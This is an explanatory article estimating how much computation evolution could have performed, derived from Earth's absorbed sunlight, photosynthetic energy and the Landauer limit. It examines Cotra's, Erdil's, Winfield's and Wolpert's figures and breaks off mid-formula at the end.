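# Estimating the computation done by evolution from the energy the Earth has received

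## The question and the form of the calculation

Natural selection took roughly 600 million years to get from the first nerve cells to the human brain. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes treat that history as a single search and ask how much computation went into it. The energy that has reached the Earth limits how many operations life can have carried out, because computation uses energy and nearly all the energy that living things use comes from the Sun. An energy-based estimate multiplies the energy received by the number of operations that each unit of energy could have powered. Published upper limits range from about 10^40 to 10^47 FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers.

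### Where the question came from

Evolution made human intelligence without foresight, and several writers have concluded that engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to make something comparable. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way from the 1970s, and the philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument as premises and a conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, split it into two versions. In the first, the success of a blind process shows that the problem cannot be extremely difficult, so clever people will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers run a search like evolution's on a computer, using programs that vary candidate designs and keep the better ones. Only the second version needs an estimate of how much computation evolution did, because without one nobody can say whether computers are fast enough for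 the search.

The figure that later writers argue about comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast of when an AI project could afford the computation to train "transformative AI", which is software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. (During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well.) Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The most demanding is the evolution anchor, which counts all the computation in all animal brains from the earliest neurons to modern humans. She put this at about 10^41 FLOP. The reasoning is that human-designed systems and training methods should be about as efficient as natural selection, so training should take about as much computation as evolution did. Cotra thought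 it roughly 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others. The report is dated July 2020, and she announced it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*.

Energy entered the discussion two years later, on 1 October 2022, when the researcher Ege Erdil posted a question on LessWrong about the evolution anchor. He was mainly worried about an observation selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask how hard it was, so the Earth's history may make evolving intelligence look easier than it is. To set up the question he needed an upper bound on evolution's computation, and he offered an argument from energy as a second way to get one. Physics limits how many bits of memory anything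 on Earth can erase in a year with the energy available. After applying some large discounts, Erdil settled on 10^45 FLOP as a safe upper bound. The argument takes up a few sentences of his post, and he goes through the discounts one by one in a separate document.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects existing criticisms of the evolution anchor and reworks Erdil's calculation. Its preferred ceilings are slightly below Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work in 2023 on a mentorship programme, at about ten hours a week for two months. They had meant to study how much computation it would take to simulate the environment in which brains evolved, but made little progress. They posted the result on 18 March 2024 during Draft Amnesty Week, an event for sharing unfinished work, with a warning that it might not be fully thought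 through or fact-checked.

So the energy method has had much less work put into it than its large exponents might suggest. Cotra's forecast prompted the method, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes the forecast's headline date, in the 2050s, as no longer plausible. The amount of computation that evolution did does not depend on that date.

### Units, bounds and guesses

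FLOP measures a total, and FLOP/s measures how many operations happen each second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because some authors write FLOPS for the rate. Shulman and Bostrom estimated from a count of neurons that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of nervous-system activity in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so in the units used here their range is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which spans thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ranges that wide are normal in this subject, so a difference of a factor of two or three between estimates means very little.

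Energy also has one unit for an amount and another for a rate. A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt lamp uses 10 joules every second and 864,000 in a day. Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its watts gives its operations per joule, the measure of efficiency that every energy-based estimate needs.

A summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives a practical reason for counting in FLOP: computation has a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" do not. The unit works well for computers but less well for worms, which do not do decimal arithmetic. Ahuja and Schmidt call the conversion to FLOP "very weird" and leave open whether operations are a suitable summary of what evolution, or even a brain, does.

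The estimates also differ in whether they are upper bounds or best guesses. The true value cannot exceed an upper bound if the stated assumptions hold, so an upper bound can be a million times too high and still be correct. A best guess is the value its author thinks most likely. In Ahuja and Schmidt's results, the upper bound is roughly three to five orders of magnitude above the best guess, even when both use the same method.

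The upper bound is the useful one for the argument about engineers. If engineers need no more computation than evolution used, and evolution used no more than some number B, then engineers need no more than B, however loose B is. If B is only a best guess, evolution may have used more, and the conclusion no longer follows. The premise that engineers need no more than evolution used is an assumption about human methods, which physics can't establish. That is why Ahuja and Schmidt call evolution's computation a "soft" upper bound. Cotra's 90% likewise leaves about a 10% chance that the true requirement is higher.

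### Three factors

Every energy-based estimate has the same form:

operations = energy received × share of it that pays for computation × operations per joule

The energy is in joules, the share is a fraction between zero and one, and the last factor is in FLOP per joule, so the joules cancel and the result is in FLOP. For example, a solar panel might receive 1,000 joules of sunlight each second and turn a fifth of it into electricity for a computer that performs 10^11 FLOP per joule. In one hour the panel receives 3.6 million joules. Multiplying by 0.2 and then by 10^11 gives 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

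For the Earth, the planet replaces the panel and something like a billion years replaces the hour. The arithmetic is still easy, and the only difficulty is choosing the factors. Because they are multiplied together, an error of one order of magnitude in any of them changes the answer by one order of magnitude, so the least certain factor determines the uncertainty of the result. Ahuja and Schmidt treat the Earth's energy budget as well known. The published versions of the calculation differ in the share and the efficiency.

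| Version | Energy received | Share that pays for computation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | The Earth's yearly energy budget, over a billion years | A small fraction, since most of the energy did nothing for evolution | The physical maximum for erasing bits, cut down because a FLOP takes many erasures and real systems waste energy |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain version | The Earth's energy budget over the same period | All of it | The efficiency of a human brain |
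| Ahuja and Schmidt, caloric version | The Earth's energy budget over the same period | All of it | The brain's operations divided by the energy the whole body takes in as food |

The spreadsheet behind the revised figures, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy cost of one FLOP, which is the same as multiplying it by operations per joule. The formula omits the share, which amounts to setting it to one and assuming that all the sunlight went into computation. The spreadsheet calls this assumption "a huge overestimate", but the result can still serve as an upper bound, provided that the efficiency figure is not too low.

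That proviso matters because the product of three upper bounds is itself an upper bound, but this is not guaranteed if any of the three is only a best guess. The line between the share and the efficiency is also partly a matter of convention. For example, one can leave the energy that keeps an animal's heart beating out of the share, because it powers no computation, or include it and use a lower number of operations per joule, as the caloric version does. Either is fine, but doing both counts the same loss twice, and the supposed upper bound could then fall below the true value.

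Cotra's estimate is based on neurons rather than energy. She multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared by the computation that all nervous systems perform at a typical moment. Erdil's estimate shares little with hers beyond the length of time, so it is a useful check.

### Three questions that look like one

The computation evolution did, the computation the Earth's energy could have powered, and the computation a computer would need to simulate evolution are three different quantities. All three are measured in FLOP, and people often compare them as if they were rival estimates of one quantity.

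The amount of computation evolution did depends on which processes one counts, and one could defend a short list or a long one. Cotra counted the activity of neurons but allowed that this might be too narrow, since for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt were unsure whether to include the decay of dead matter, the extinction of species or the loss of genes from a population.

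Estimating the most computation that the energy could have powered avoids much of this trouble. If the assumed number of operations per joule is at least as high as anything on Earth achieved, multiplying it by the energy gives a ceiling that covers neurons, DNA and any other process that should count. The method's main attraction is that we don't have to decide first which processes those are. Ahuja and Schmidt take Erdil's total to include all neural activity plus a significant surplus, so they consider it a more reliable ceiling than Cotra's on the quantity she was estimating. However, such a ceiling gives almost no information about how far below it the true value lies.

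Neither amount puts a limit on the energy a simulation would use. A computer that simulates a physical process has to calculate the process's next state, which the process itself does not have to do. A gram of water that falls one metre releases about a hundredth of a joule. It contains some 3 × 10^22 molecules, so a computer that performs 10^11 operations per joule would use about 3 × 10^11 joules to perform one operation per molecule. One step of a very crude simulation would therefore take around thirty trillion times the energy of the fall. Ahuja and Schmidt likewise say that simulating the Earth might take more energy than the Earth's whole energy budget supplies.

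Ahuja and Schmidt's table of criticisms lists Erdil's 10^45 FLOP under the heading of simulating the whole Earth, one row below a proposal to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom, at 10^60. Erdil's figure estimates how much computation the available energy could have supported, while the atomic figure estimates how much a simulation would need, so the gap of fifteen orders of magnitude between them is not a disagreement. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the critics they survey do not explicitly separate the computation evolution actually took from what people would need to simulate it, and that Erdil's figure probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

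The separation is imperfect, because even an estimate based on neuron counts involves some simulation. Cotra assigns a nematode, a tiny worm, about 10^4 FLOP/s, meaning the arithmetic needed to reproduce what its nervous system does. The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the soil, food and predators around the worm. Evolution did not need that computation either, since it had, in Shulman and Bostrom's phrase, a physically realistic world "for free".

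## How much energy the Earth and its life have received

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts through each square metre that faces it directly. The Earth intercepts as much of this light as a flat disk of the same radius, 6,371 kilometres, which has an area of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres. The incident energy, meaning all the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, is therefore 1.74 × 10^17 watts. UCAR, a consortium of universities that study the atmosphere, gets the same result in a worked example.

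Clouds, airborne particles and bright ground such as snow reflect 29% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth back to space, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*. The air, land and sea absorb the other 71%, or 1.23 × 10^17 watts. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the Earth absorbs 3.9 × 10^24 joules a year and 3.9 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. Erdil's energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year matches the yearly figure after rounding.

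NASA also gives averages over the planet's whole surface, which can be used as a check. A sphere has four times the area of a disk of the same radius, so the average square metre receives 340 watts, of which it absorbs 240. Multiplying 240 by the Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres gives 1.22 × 10^17 watts. A 2021 energy budget from the UN's climate panel, reproduced in UCAR's *Earth's Energy Budget Diagram*, gives the reflected light as 100 watts per square metre, give or take 2. That error is less than 1% of the 240 watts absorbed.

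The 4 × 10^24 joules that Ahuja and Schmidt use is plainly the energy the Earth absorbs, though they describe it as the balance between the energy it receives and the energy it radiates back to space. That balance is far smaller, because the Earth radiates away almost everything it absorbs. Clamons, in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, puts the surplus that the planet currently keeps, and that warms the climate, at 0.6 watts per square metre, one four-hundredth of the 240 absorbed. Absorbed energy is the right quantity for this purpose, because sunlight can drive chemistry on its way through the Earth's air, water and living things, while the infrared heat that leaves is too weak to do so. Ahuja and Schmidt also swap two of the percentages, giving 23% as reflected and 29% as absorbed by the atmosphere, but neither figure enters their total.

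### The choice of period and the fainter young Sun

The starting date affects the total more than any of these constants. Erdil, and Ahuja and Schmidt following him, count a billion years, which is roughly Cotra's date for the first neurons. Starting 600 million years ago lowers the total to 2.3 × 10^33 joules. Cotra's own calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt present it, rounds a billion years to 10^16 seconds, which is only about 320 million years. That difference in time alone creates a factor of three between her neuron-based estimate and the energy-based estimate for a full billion years.

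One can also argue for starting the count much earlier, at the origin of life, because brains are made of cells, and natural selection had been shaping cells, genes and proteins for a very long time before the first neurons appeared. Life is at least 3.8 billion years old, so the count would cover about four billion years. At today's rate of sunlight, that gives 1.6 × 10^34 joules.

The Sun was fainter then, however. In its core, four hydrogen nuclei fuse into one helium nucleus, so the number of particles falls. The core contracts and gets hotter, and because fusion speeds up steeply with temperature, the Sun brightens as it ages. Feulner (2012), in *The faint young Sun problem*, gives a simple formula for this, which the astrophysicist Douglas Gough published in 1981. With the Sun's age t in billions of years, it is

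brightness at age t ÷ brightness today = 1 / (1 + 0.4 × (1 − t / 4.57))

The formula gives 71% of today's brightness at t = 0. *Setting the Stage* (Segura, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the newborn Sun at about 70%, and at 75–80% during the Archean, the eon from 4.0 to 2.5 billion years ago in which the earliest clear traces of life appear. The formula's average is 97% of today's brightness over the last 600 million years, 96% over the last billion and 86% over the last four billion. Using these averages lowers the four-billion-year total from 1.6 × 10^34 to 1.3 × 10^34 joules but barely changes the one-billion-year total.

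Some researchers have proposed that the young Sun was heavier, and therefore brighter, than these models suggest, which would help to explain how the early Earth's oceans stayed unfrozen. About 6% more mass would have made it as bright as it is today. *Constraints on the Early Luminosity History of the Sun* (Basinger, Pinsonneault and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with models that track the Sun's rotation and mass loss. It found that the Sun could have lost at most about 0.14% of its mass since birth, and that its brightness in the Archean could have differed from the standard history by no more than 0.5%. Even with no correction for a fainter early Sun, the four-billion-year total would be only a sixth higher.

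Nobody knows how much light the Earth reflected billions of years ago. A planet covered in ice would have reflected much more than 29%, but Feulner lists several independent signs of liquid water in the Archean, such as ripple marks and lava that solidified underwater. An Earth with fewer clouds would have reflected less. The absorbed energy cannot exceed the incident energy, so the incident figure, which is 1.4 times as large as the absorbed figure, is an upper bound for any climate.

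Heat from the Earth's interior adds almost nothing to the energy from sunlight. Davies and Davies (2010), in *Earth's Surface Heat Flux*, used 38,347 heat flow measurements to estimate the total flow at 47 ± 2 trillion watts, or 0.04% of the absorbed sunlight. The young Earth lost heat faster, but even ten times the present flow would have been less than 1% of the absorbed sunlight.

Together, these choices change the total by less than one order of magnitude. The longest period gives a total about six times that of the shortest, and everything else changes the total by a factor of less than two.

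### How much of the energy reached living things

Most of the absorbed sunlight warms the atmosphere and the surface. By NASA's figures, the atmosphere absorbs 23 of every 100 joules that arrive, and the surface absorbs 48. The surface then loses about 25 of those 48 joules by evaporating water, 5 by warming air that rises, and 17 as infrared radiation. Photosynthesis uses too little energy to be listed separately.

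One can estimate the energy that life captures from the carbon that plants, algae and bacteria turn into living matter. Clamons gives roughly 50 billion tonnes a year on land and the same again in the sea. If the carbon is in the form of glucose, each gram of carbon holds about 39,000 joules of chemical energy, so a hundred billion tonnes a year holds 3.9 × 10^21 joules, one thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. Crockford, in *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, gives 200 billion tonnes for today's primary production, which would hold two thousandths. The two figures probably differ because plants burn about half of the carbon they fix to keep themselves alive, and an estimate of new growth leaves that half out.

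Photosynthesis captures so little sunlight mainly because plants usually run short of water, nitrogen, phosphorus or, at sea, iron before they run short of light. Much of the light also falls on deserts and snowfields, or warms the ocean before it reaches any plankton.

The figure of a thousandth also counts only the energy that ends up stored. Clamons uses a best-case efficiency of about 10% from absorbed light to finished plant matter, so photosynthetic cells take in at least ten times as much light energy as they store. Life's share of the absorbed sunlight is therefore about a thousandth if we count stored energy, and at least a hundredth if we count the light that cells take in. Erdil's discount for energy that did nothing for evolution is in the same range, at two to three orders of magnitude. He described it as rough, but the carbon figures support it.

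The share was smaller in the past. Before photosynthesis, organisms lived on chemical energy from sources such as the hydrogen and dissolved iron that come out of volcanic vents. Production was then between a thousand and a million times lower than today, according to *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities. Heat from the Earth's interior is more than a third as large as the energy that photosynthesis stores today, but very little of that heat ever came in a form that organisms could use. According to *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere* (Stüeken, 2025), nutrients have held life back more than energy has since about three billion years ago. By then, some bacteria had begun to split water in photosynthesis, as plants do now, and water is nearly unlimited.

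Production still stayed low for a long time. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* cites upper estimates for the sea in the Precambrian, the time before about 540 million years ago, equivalent to 2 to 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Life on land may have added to this before plants existed. The same study measured a living mat of microbes and calculated that similar mats on 5% of the late Archean land could have supplied up to a tenth of the world's production. Planavsky et al. (2021) also argue that production on land was significant well before land plants. The total did not climb steadily. Researchers quoted in Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* found chemical traces of an enormous drop in the amount of life about 2.05 billion years ago.

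Crockford and his colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 10^20 tonnes of carbon have passed through primary production since life began, roughly a hundred times all the carbon in the Earth. They compiled many existing estimates of past production, based mainly on the oxygen in sulfate from ancient salt deposits. The mix of isotopes (atoms of different weight) in that oxygen depends on how productive life was when the salt formed. At 39,000 joules per gram of carbon, the total is 3.9 × 10^30 joules, or about 0.03% of the sunlight absorbed over the same time.

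Life captured most of this energy late in the Earth's history. If production had stayed at today's 200 billion tonnes a year for the last 390 million years, that period would account for nearly four fifths of the total. This fits Crockford's finding that land plants have probably contributed more than any other group, though cyanobacteria, the bacteria that first split water, remain a plausible alternative. The choice of period therefore changes the total sunlight several times over but makes much less difference to the energy that life captured. Counting from the first neurons leaves out more than two thirds of the sunlight but probably only a small part of the photosynthesis.

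### The energy cost of evolving humans

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, also approached the question from energy, some years before Erdil. He wanted to counter the idea that artificial evolution would soon produce machines more intelligent than people, and he expected it to require too much energy. His *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* gives an upper and a lower bound on the energy nature used to produce humans. He works in exajoules (1 EJ is 10^18 joules) and does not convert the energy into operations.

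For the upper bound, he adds up all the energy that photosynthesis has stored. He takes today's rate as 3,000 EJ a year and applies it to the last 390 million years, because plants had spread widely over the land by the middle of the Devonian period. That gives 1.17 × 10^12 EJ. For the roughly three billion years before then, he counts only photosynthesis in the sea. Land and sea contribute about equally today, so he uses half the modern rate, 1,500 EJ a year, and gets 4.5 × 10^12 EJ. The total is 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, or 5.7 × 10^30 joules. He calls it an upper bound because some of this energy ended up in coal, oil and gas without ever powering a living thing.

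This is less than 50% higher than the 3.9 × 10^12 EJ that follows from Crockford's carbon total, but the agreement is partly luck, because two apparent errors in Winfield's rates partly cancel. His rate for the recent past looks too low by a factor of two or three, since 200 billion tonnes of carbon a year is about 7,800 EJ. His rate for the early sea looks too high by a factor of 6 to 19, since 2 to 6 billion tonnes of carbon hold only about 80 to 230 EJ. The second error is larger, so the total errs on the safe side by being too high.

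The lower bound includes only the energy used by our direct ancestors. Winfield traces the human line back through seven stages, using the list of common ancestors in Richard Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale*. For each stage, he estimates how much energy an individual used per day, its age at reproduction, and how many individuals were alive at once. He then multiplies the energy an individual used before reproducing by the number of individuals and the number of generations in the stage. The total for all seven stages is about 8,000 EJ.

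The printed inputs do not produce that total. In every one of the seven stages, multiplying them out gives a tenth of the printed result:

| Stage | Length (million years) | Energy per individual (kJ per day) | Population | Printed result (EJ) | Product of the inputs (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominid | 6 | 8,500 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primate | 20 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammal | 150 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
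| Land vertebrate | 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrate | 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organism | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organism | 3,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 109 | 11 |
| Total | 3,676 | | | 7,887 | 789 |

The likely cause is a mistake in converting kilojoules to exajoules. The corrected figure, about 800 EJ, is roughly the energy of three months of photosynthesis at the rate Winfield uses, or one and a half times the energy people consumed in 2010.

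The table leaves out the age at reproduction because it cancels. Doubling it doubles the energy each individual uses before reproducing and halves the number of generations. The total is therefore daily energy times population times days. It can be no more accurate than the population sizes, and Winfield says he can do little more than guess at these. Mammals make up 69% of the total. If the ancestral mammals numbered 1,000 at a time instead of 10,000, the "lower bound" would fall to about 300 EJ. The inputs for the single-celled stage are also odd. Winfield uses the daily energy he gives elsewhere for a one-milligram organism, which weighs about a billion times as much as a typical bacterium, and a population of 100 million, which would fit in a pinch of soil. That stage contributes so little that these inputs hardly affect the total.

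A more serious doubt is that the lower bound may leave out too much. Winfield excludes every branch of the tree of life from the point where it splits from the human line. He thinks this is uncontroversial for lungfish and starfish, but much less so for insects and plants. Our ancestors ate both, and many flowering plants need insects to pollinate them. The energy actually required must lie somewhere above 800 EJ, if his guesses are about right, and below 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, a range of nearly ten orders of magnitude.

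Winfield does not try to narrow it, because he thinks it is almost certainly impossible to know how much of the Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve. Species evolve in response to one another, as when prey get faster because their predators have. Organisms also change their own and other species' environments, which biologists call niche construction, and the changed environments then select for different traits. To say that some beetle was unnecessary, one would have to know how the plants, birds and mammals around it would have evolved without it, how their neighbours would then have evolved, and so on.

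He seems right about the exact share, though some limits are easy to set. The total energy used must be more than 800 exajoules, since that figure covers the animals but not growing their food. An upper bound on evolution's computation can include every organism. Erdil's upper bound starts from all the absorbed sunlight, which is about a thousand times more energy than life has ever stored.

Any of the following totals can be converted from joules to operations. The sunlight figures assume that the Earth has always reflected 29% of incoming sunlight, except for the incident energy, which doesn't depend on reflection.

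| Energy counted | Period | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| Incident sunlight at today's brightness | 1 billion years | 5.5 × 10^33 |
| Absorbed sunlight at today's brightness (Erdil; Ahuja and Schmidt) | 1 billion years | 4 × 10^33 |
| Absorbed sunlight, corrected for the fainter Sun | 600 million years | 2.3 × 10^33 |
| Absorbed sunlight, corrected for the fainter Sun | 1 billion years | 3.7 × 10^33 |
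| Absorbed sunlight, corrected for the fainter Sun | 4 billion years | 1.3 × 10^34 |
| Photosynthesis, upper bound (Winfield) | About 3.4 billion years | 5.7 × 10^30 |
| Primary production, from the carbon total (Crockford) | Since life began | 3.9 × 10^30 |
| Direct human ancestors only, as printed (Winfield) | About 3.7 billion years | 7.9 × 10^21 |
| Direct human ancestors only, recomputed | About 3.7 billion years | 7.9 × 10^20 |

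## Converting energy into bit erasures

To convert joules into operations, we need the least energy an operation can use. There is such a minimum for bit erasure, which means resetting a two-state memory to a fixed state so that its earlier state can't be recovered from it. In lectures in 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer at a given temperature has to give off heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, answered the question for erasure in 1961 (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*). His minimum depends only on temperature, so it is the same for a silicon chip and a living cell at the same temperature.

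### Why erasure gives off heat

The simplest possible memory is a box that holds one gas molecule, with a partition across the middle. If the molecule is on the left, the memory holds a 0, and if it is on the right, a 1. To erase the memory, we take out the partition, slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half, and put the partition back. The molecule is now on the left, whichever side it started on. *The physics of forgetting* uses a box like this to derive Landauer's result.

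Erasure has halved the number of states that the molecule could be in. Entropy measures that number on a logarithmic scale:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of possible states, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. (Kelvins, written K, count from absolute zero, so 300 K is 27 °C.) Halving W lowers the entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the box and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T is at least k ln 2, and

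Q ≥ kT ln 2

This least amount of heat is the Landauer limit. The piston gives the same amount. A gas of one molecule in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V, and adding up the work of slowly compressing it to half its volume gives kT ln 2. The walls keep the molecule at temperature T throughout, so its average energy does not change, and all of the work leaves the box as heat.

*Information Is Not Physical* (2026) reports that the heat measured in experiments approaches kT ln 2 as a bit is erased more slowly. It argues that this does not make information a form of energy. The heat is released in going from two possibilities to one.

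At 300 K the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) reports the same figure, as 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg (10^-7 joules), from a paper by the astrophysicists Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that today's computers use about a billion times more energy than the limit.

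The Earth absorbs 3.9 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, which could pay for 1.4 × 10^45 erasures. Over a billion years the total is 1.4 × 10^54. The other energy totals convert in the same way:

| Energy counted | Joules | Erasures at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Incident sunlight, 1 billion years | 5.5 × 10^33 | 1.9 × 10^54 |
| Absorbed sunlight, 1 billion years | 4 × 10^33 | 1.4 × 10^54 |
| Absorbed sunlight, 600 million years | 2.3 × 10^33 | 8 × 10^53 |
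| Absorbed sunlight, 4 billion years | 1.3 × 10^34 | 4.5 × 10^54 |
| Primary production since life began | 3.9 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^51 |
| Direct human ancestors only, recomputed | 7.9 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^41 |

### Why the temperature matters

The limit is proportional to temperature, so a memory at 3 K could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. Erdil started from 3 K, which is close to the temperature of deep space. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he divided 4 × 10^24 joules a year by about 3 × 10^-23 joules per bit and got 10^47 erasures a year. He then took off two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is near 300 K. This corrects his final answer, but the intermediate figure of 10^47 is a hundred times too high for life on Earth.

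An organism in surroundings at 300 K would not save energy by erasing bits at 3 K. Starting at 3 K has some logic because Erdil's LessWrong post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, describes the limit in terms of how much energy the Earth can radiate, and the Earth radiates into very cold space. But the heat from an erasure first has to get there. Suppose an organism kept its memory at 3 K with a perfect refrigerator. Each erasure would release only 2.9 × 10^-23 joules inside the refrigerator, but moving that heat out to surroundings at 300 K would take at least 99 joules of work per joule of heat. The total would be 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the same energy needed for an erasure at 300 K.

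The alternative is to radiate the heat straight into space from a surface at 3 K. A surface's radiated power rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so very cold surfaces radiate almost nothing. The Earth radiates away the energy it absorbs from sunlight at an effective temperature of 255 K. To do this at 3 K, it would need (255/3)^4, or about 50 million, times its present surface area. A sphere with that area would have a radius of 46 million kilometres, roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun at its closest.

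The LessWrong post *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* runs into the same difficulty. It applies the Landauer limit at 2.73 K to the Sun's entire energy output and gets 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second. A commenter pointed out that a shell around the Sun would need a radius of about 15% of a light-year to stay as cold as 4 K.

Organisms on Earth are active only between roughly 0 °C and 120 °C, and the Landauer limit changes by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. So 300 K is a good enough choice, because the uncertainty it adds is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the other factors.

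### Counting entropy instead of energy

One can also bound the number of erasures without choosing a temperature for the memory. Every erasure adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to its surroundings, whatever their temperature. The Earth cannot accumulate entropy for a billion years without getting steadily hotter, so it has to send the entropy into space. Dividing the entropy the Earth exports by k ln 2 therefore gives an upper limit on the number of erasures.

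The Earth can export entropy because the light it gives off is much cooler than the light it takes in. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 K, while the infrared radiation that leaves the Earth has an effective temperature of 255 K. The energy in and out is nearly equal, but the Earth emits about 23 infrared photons (particles of light) for every photon of sunlight it absorbs, and spreading the same energy over more photons raises its entropy. For radiation from a body at temperature T, each joule carries an entropy of 4/(3T). The Earth absorbs and emits 1.23 × 10^17 joules a second, so the net export per second is

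(4/3) × 1.23 × 10^17 × (1/255 − 1/5,800) = 6.1 × 10^14 joules per kelvin

Dividing by k ln 2, which is 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin, gives 6.4 × 10^37 erasures a second, or 2.0 × 10^45 a year. The energy calculation gave 1.4 × 10^45 a year, so the two agree within a factor of 1.5. Both start from the same absorbed sunlight, so their agreement supports the conversion but doesn't independently check the energy figure.

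The two figures differ because heat released at the surface at 300 K gains entropy as it passes up through colder air, and again when it leaves as radiation. A memory floating in the upper atmosphere might use some of that increase, but an organism on the ground or in the sea could not, so the lower figure is the better upper limit for life.

### Wolpert's bound on the biosphere

Organisms do more complicated things than reset single bits. A bacterium, for instance, senses the chemicals around it and swims one way or another. The physicist David Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, worked out the least free energy, meaning energy that can do work, that any physical system needs to turn a given set of inputs into a given set of outputs. The outputs may depend on the inputs in any way and may be partly random. In simplified form,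 his result is

minimum free energy = change in stored energy + kT × (S before − S after)

Wolpert calls the first term labour, which includes making and breaking chemical bonds. The second term is the energy the computation requires. In it, S is the unpredictability of the state, −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible states, where p is the probability of each.

Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 lowers S from ln 2 to zero, so the formula gives Landauer's kT ln 2. If the bit has a 90% chance of being 0, S starts at 0.33 instead of 0.69, and erasing it takes less than half as much energy. A cell that detects one of eight equally likely conditions and responds with one of two equally likely actions lowers S by ln 8 − ln 2, the same as erasing two unbiased bits.

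A computation can also yield more energy than it uses, because a system that goes from a definite state to a random one can draw energy from the heat around it. Wolpert concludes that natural selection should favour organisms that are precise where precision helps them survive and as noisy as possible everywhere else.

Real organisms need more energy than this minimum. Reaching the minimum requires machinery suited to how often each input occurs, so an organism that evolved in one environment wastes energy in another. It also requires operating very slowly. Wolpert gives the example of an impala fleeing a tiger, which can't benefit from working out the best direction to run if doing so takes forever.

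He then applies the result to the whole planet. A system that receives free energy at a limited rate can compute only at a limited rate, using whatever energy is left after it does physical work. The solar free energy that reaches the Earth, plus a little heat from the interior, therefore sets an upper bound on the biosphere's rate of computation. The bound holds however one divides the biosphere's physical condition into distinct states. It would also hold for a human civilisation that stayed on the surface and used all of the planet's energy.

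Wolpert gives no figure for this bound. In bits, it is close to the 1.4 × 10^45 a year from the energy calculation, because nearly all of the energy in sunlight is free energy.

The argument also covers natural selection, which matters more here than the bacterium or the impala. Wolpert suggests treating the present generation of a population and its environment as the input, and the next generation, after selection, as the output. The formula then gives the minimum free energy needed for natural selection. An energy-based estimate can therefore arguably include selection among variants.

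Wolpert's formula limits the drop in unpredictability per second. A process that rearranges information without any such drop does not count toward that limit, even if it takes a trillion steps. In their slides *The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*, Wolpert and Grochow leave open how far below the limit the biosphere stays.

### Operations per second on a planet's surface

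Caleb Scharf, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Olaf Witkowski, of Cross Labs in Kyoto, have tried to narrow that gap. Astronomers usually judge whether a planet could support life by asking whether it could have liquid water. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, propose asking how much computation the planet could support. For any one biological process, they give

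operations per second ≤ ε × P / (α × kT ln 2)

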